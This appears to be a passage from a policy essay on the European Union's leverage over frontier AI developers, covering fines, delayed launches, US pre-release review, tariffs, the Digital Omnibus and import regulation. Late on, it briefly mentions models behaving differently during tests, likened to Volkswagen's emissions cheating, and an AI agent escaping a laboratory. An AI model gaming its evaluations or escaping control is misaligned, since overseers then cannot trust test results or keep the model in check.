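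### The leverage test with OpenAI's revenue

A fine imposed on OpenAI in 2026 could be at most 3% of its 2025 revenue. That revenue was about $13 billion, so the maximum would be about $390 million. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, so the maximum will rise with the company's sales.

OpenAI does not publish its European revenue. If Europe accounts for a quarter of its total revenue, somewhat below Alphabet's figure for a wider region, that is about $3.3 billion a year. Leaving would save OpenAI the cost of serving those customers. If the saving is half the revenue, V is about $1.6 billion a year. If OpenAI could recover 20% of V elsewhere, a year's exclusion would cost it roughly $1.3 billion.

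The cost of compliance is also an estimate. Forty extra staff at $600,000 each would cost $24 million a year, and outside evaluations of five models at $4 million each would add $20 million. Another $16 million for security, records and lawyers brings the total to $60 million. That total could easily be wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI was already doing much of this work, so the additional cost of the EU's rules may be closer to $20 million.

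A three-month delay would cost far more. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, OpenAI would forgo $325 million in sales, or about $160 million after subtracting the cost of serving customers. Some customers would also switch to a rival permanently, so $300 million is a reasonable round figure for the total cost. A delay in Europe alone would cost about a quarter of that.

The table shows how likely each punishment would have to be, on its own, before OpenAI would rather comply.

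| Demand | Cost to OpenAI | Needed chance of the maximum fine | Needed chance of a year's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties beyond what it already did | $20 million | 5% | 1.5% |
| All the safety duties, starting from nothing | $60 million | 15% | 5% |
| Three-month delay in Europe only | $75 million | 19% | 6% |
| Three-month delay worldwide | $300 million | 77% | 23% |

The Commission could easily obtain what the first row describes. Even a developer that thinks the Commission is timid would probably spend $20 million to avoid a small risk of losing the European market, especially since European banks and hospitals may refuse to buy from a supplier in legal trouble. The Commission could not obtain what the last row describes in ordinary circumstances, because it would have to make exclusion a serious possibility, and it has never excluded a frontier model. If it did demand a delay,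 OpenAI could delay the release only in Europe, which would cost much less, and people in other countries would get the untested model on schedule.

The fine is a much stronger deterrent for Google. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $403 billion, so its maximum fine would be roughly $12 billion, about 30 times OpenAI's. A 0.5% chance of that fine outweighs a $60 million compliance bill, and a 2.5% chance outweighs a delay costing $300 million. Yet most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, and its models are not 30 times as dangerous as OpenAI's. Fines based on turnover put the most pressure on developers owned by rich conglomerates and the least on specialist laboratories, whose models may be just as capable. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the power to restrict a model is the more serious threat, at least while their sales are much smaller than Alphabet's.

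## How falling behind weakens a regulator

The Commission's power to restrict a model matters only if developers believe officials might use it. Many critics of European regulation doubt officials would. In December 2023, days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

Critics argue that as frontier models become more useful, a country without its own loses more by shutting one out. In the earlier invented examples, a year's exclusion cost the developer €2.7 billion and users with no fallback €12 billion. Officials facing such a loss will hesitate, so q in the leverage test falls towards zero, and the rules then bind only companies that would have behaved well anyway.

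But a country that depends more on a model also pays more for it, so V rises. If the developer's potential loss doubles to €5.4 billion while the chance of exclusion halves from 10% to 5%, its expected loss is still €270 million. The critics are right only if the chance of exclusion falls by a larger factor than the potential loss grows. That could happen if developers hold back products, their home government intervenes, the regulator softens its own rules, or the state has invested too much in AI companies to police them.

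### Products that come late to Europe

Euronews (2026) reports that technology companies increasingly blame EU rules for late launches. The best data are in the Centre for the Governance of AI's report *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these models, 11% launched later in the EU than in the United States or never launched there, and the figure for Britain was 7%. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

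Delays have become rarer, and no publicly released model came late to Britain or the EU in the first five months of 2026. Britain never had to wait for the model that led Epoch AI's capability ranking. The EU waited once, 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though software developers there could use the model from the first day.

The table lists some well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, including products built on language models.

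| Product | Reason for the delay | Length of the EU delay | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, a chatbot | Irish regulator's objection to training on users' posts | Nine months from Meta's pause, to March 2025 | Both: Meta began with a limited version, and later trained on posts with an opt-out |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Digital Markets Act | Five months, to spring 2025 | Mostly Apple |
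| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | Local rules, which OpenAI did not specify | Twelve weeks, to February 2025 | OpenAI, as far as is known |
| Siri AI | Digital Markets Act | No launch date as of June 2026 | Neither side by then |

The Siri dispute shows how both sides bargain. The Digital Markets Act makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. Apple said equal access would expose users' data to other companies' assistants, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual launch over 18 months. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption and that EU law was "non-negotiable" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). It was Apple's second such delay in Europe (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

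These cases suggest that companies use delay to bargain but rarely stay away. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

Even a single country can go without a model until its developer makes changes. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country. The service returned after four weeks with an age check and a way for Europeans to object to training on their personal data. Italy had no frontier developer and no fallback model. The same authority had less success with DeepSeek in January 2025. The Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek gives its models away and probably earned very little from Italians, so V was small.

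Safety rules should cause fewer delays than data protection or competition law, because they cost less and do not threaten a company's business model. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays in the two markets mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though its data stop before enforcement of the Act began.

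Public compute would have prevented few of these delays. Only nine of the 68 had mainly non-regulatory causes, such as missing language support or a shortage of compute, and more European chips could at best have helped with some of those.

### Washington's first look

A developer that is willing to sell in Europe may still need permission from its own government. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a process for giving American officials early access to the most capable models:

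1. Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The government helps to choose those partners.

The process is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration cleared a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI also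 said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026).

Officials finished the detailed framework in August and kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it excludes open models and that companies did not know whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a quiet shift of decisions about access from open politics to national security. An ally will find these decisions harder to contest because it cannot see the test results behind them.

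Britain soon felt the effects. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The administration dropped the request about two weeks later, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Its reasons are unclear.

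This is the best evidence for the critics' view. Britain had expert testers, public compute and good relations with both companies, but it still depended on a decision in Washington, and would have even with twenty times as many chips.

The EU's position is somewhat different because its rights come from law. A developer must send the AI Office a safety report before it sells a new model in Europe, and an American head start of 30 days does not remove that duty. US and EU rules would conflict if Washington prohibited developers from showing a model to foreign officials at all. The United States could do this, but an American company that then received a formal EU demand for access would have to break one government's rules or give up its European sales.

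### Tariffs against digital rules

The United States can also punish a country for its rules. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August, he threatened to impose higher tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to limit exports of American chips to them.

The EU has given less ground. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, despite the threat, and in December it fined X. The United States responded by refusing visas to a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, and several campaigners. In July 2026, as officials prepared a technology dialogue with Washington, Regnier repeated that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU still cooperated with the United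 States on hardware, and a week earlier had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and minerals.

The pressure may still work in ways that are hard to see, because officials can postpone a case or choose a smaller fine without saying why. The preparations for formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that officials have not been deterred entirely.

These trade threats have little to do with a country's AI capability. Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and a Canadian frontier laboratory would not have changed that. China has near-frontier developers, but it won tariff relief in 2025 largely by restricting exports of rare earth minerals. Buying more AI chips could increase a government's exposure, because the August threat also covered chips.

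### What the digital omnibus changed

A regulator may also weaken its rules before anyone threatens it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first substantial revision of the AI Act, looks like an obvious example. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying only some of the rules. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

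| Part of the AI Act | What the omnibus did |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Postponed the rules from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed the rules from August 2027 to August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content | Gave systems already on sale until 2 December 2026 |
| Prohibited uses | Added new ones |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Left the core duties alone |
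| Fines for those providers | Kept the start date of August 2026 |
| Supervision of AI systems built on a company's own model | Put the AI Office in charge, with some exceptions |

The rules for high-risk systems were delayed because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains. Lawmakers rejected some of the proposed relief. Mondaq notes that they restored the duty to register systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules.

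If anything, the omnibus made supervision of frontier developers stricter. Your AI Reference confirms that the core duties on general-purpose models did not change. The AI Office gained exclusive authority over products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model or a sister company's. The European Parliament's summary adds that the Commission must give the office adequate staff and money, but it gives no figures.

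The revision mainly eased the rules for companies that build or use AI for hiring, lending or medical devices, many of them European. If fear of losing access to American models had driven it, the frontier duties would have been the obvious ones to cut. Fear of falling behind did affect the law, but the worry was mostly that European industry would become less competitive. A less flattering explanation is that the frontier duties survived because complying with them already cost the companies they covered little.

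The Commission may also have softened its approach outside the omnibus. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw its draft AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The announcement came in the same week that Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris. The Commission said that lawmakers had no prospect of agreeing on the draft, which was plausible, but victims lost a possible route to compensation from frontier developers and others.

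More public compute did not prevent any of this. The Commission announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025, and JUPITER opened that September, two months before the Commission proposed the delay. The computers and the omnibus were both responses to the worry that Europe was falling behind.

### When the regulator is also an investor

France is the best-known example of a government defending its own AI company. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, took part when Mistral raised its first €105 million in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the most capable models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, also campaigned against strict rules.

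France won some concessions, including lighter duties for open models without systemic risk. But the Act kept binding rules for the most capable models, and France dropped its opposition in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended the French company as an independent European alternative.

The French state's stake was small, and Germany took the same position while hoping its own start-up, Aleph Alpha, would succeed. Wanting a national champion therefore probably mattered more than owning shares.

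A newer case involves much more money. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales there, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The administration also argued that these sales would keep China dependent on American technology, so the money may not have been the deciding factor. Still, a government that collects a quarter of the revenue has a financial reason to approve the next sale. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case of a similar conflict over AI models, in which a president blocks one company's release but allows a release by a competitor that the president's family has invested in.

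Supporters of public ownership reply that an owner gets information and a say in decisions. Shareholders with a board seat see internal papers and can object before a decision becomes public. A government that owns a computer can also see how much capacity each user takes.

Volkswagen is a discouraging precedent. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the company's votes and two seats on its supervisory board. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. American researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and California and federal regulators forced the company to admit the deception in 2015. Those regulators had no seat on the board, but they could test the cars and block sales of new models.

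Governments can reduce the conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it by giving the two roles to separate bodies. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too close to the industry. The EU's AI Office belongs to the same Commission department that promotes AI factories and gigafactories. This has not caused a visible problem, but the office has not yet had to act against a European developer. More public compute would make the conflict worse, because if a gigafactory customer failed, the public investment would fail too.

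### Rules for imported aircraft, medicines and cars

The simplest objection to the critics is that countries regulate imports all the time. Australia's last car factory closed in 2017, but the country still sets safety standards for new cars, and in 2025 it introduced limits on their average carbon dioxide emissions. Neither Australia nor Singapore makes large airliners, but in March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed, both countries stopped flights by the model a day before the United States did.

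A medicines regulator doesn't need to be able to invent a drug either. It makes the manufacturer pay for trials, examines the results, and can refuse approval. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett has likened a proposed review of frontier models to drug approval, according to AI Central.

The comparison holds well for the products a developer sells. A regulator can demand test results and documents before a sale, and checking a product usually costs far less than creating it. A threat to exclude a product is also more believable when buyers have alternatives. Airlines could fly Airbus aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded, and a hospital could switch from one American developer's model to another's.

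A regulator's influence still depends on the size of its market. Australia buys little more than 1% of the world's new cars, so its safety standards largely follow international ones. It can keep an unsafe car out, but it could hardly make Toyota redesign one for the whole world. The EU's share of the AI market is much larger than Australia's share of the car market, so it can expect more influence over how products are designed.

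AI is also harder to regulate than these imports for other reasons. An aircraft design stays much the same for years, while a developer may replace its best model within weeks, so test results soon go out of date. A model may also behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did. Public compute helps a little with this, mainly for open models.

The United States wants foreign airlines to buy Boeings and has agreements with foreign regulators that make approval easier, but it has not treated frontier models the same way. An importer that worries about losing supply will be more cautious about refusing a product.

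The comparison fails most seriously for harm that does not depend on a local sale. Australia could protect its passengers from the 737 MAX by keeping it out of Australian airspace. Excluding a model from Europe would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using it against a European hospital, or stop an AI agent from escaping a laboratory in California.

Countries that import aircraft have a similar weakness because they rely heavily on the maker's home regulator. Most had accepted the American approval of the 737 MAX and grounded it only after two crashes had killed 346 people. They still had time to do so before a third crash, but a country that relies on foreign regulators to supervise AI development may not get the same chance if the first serious accident is much larger.
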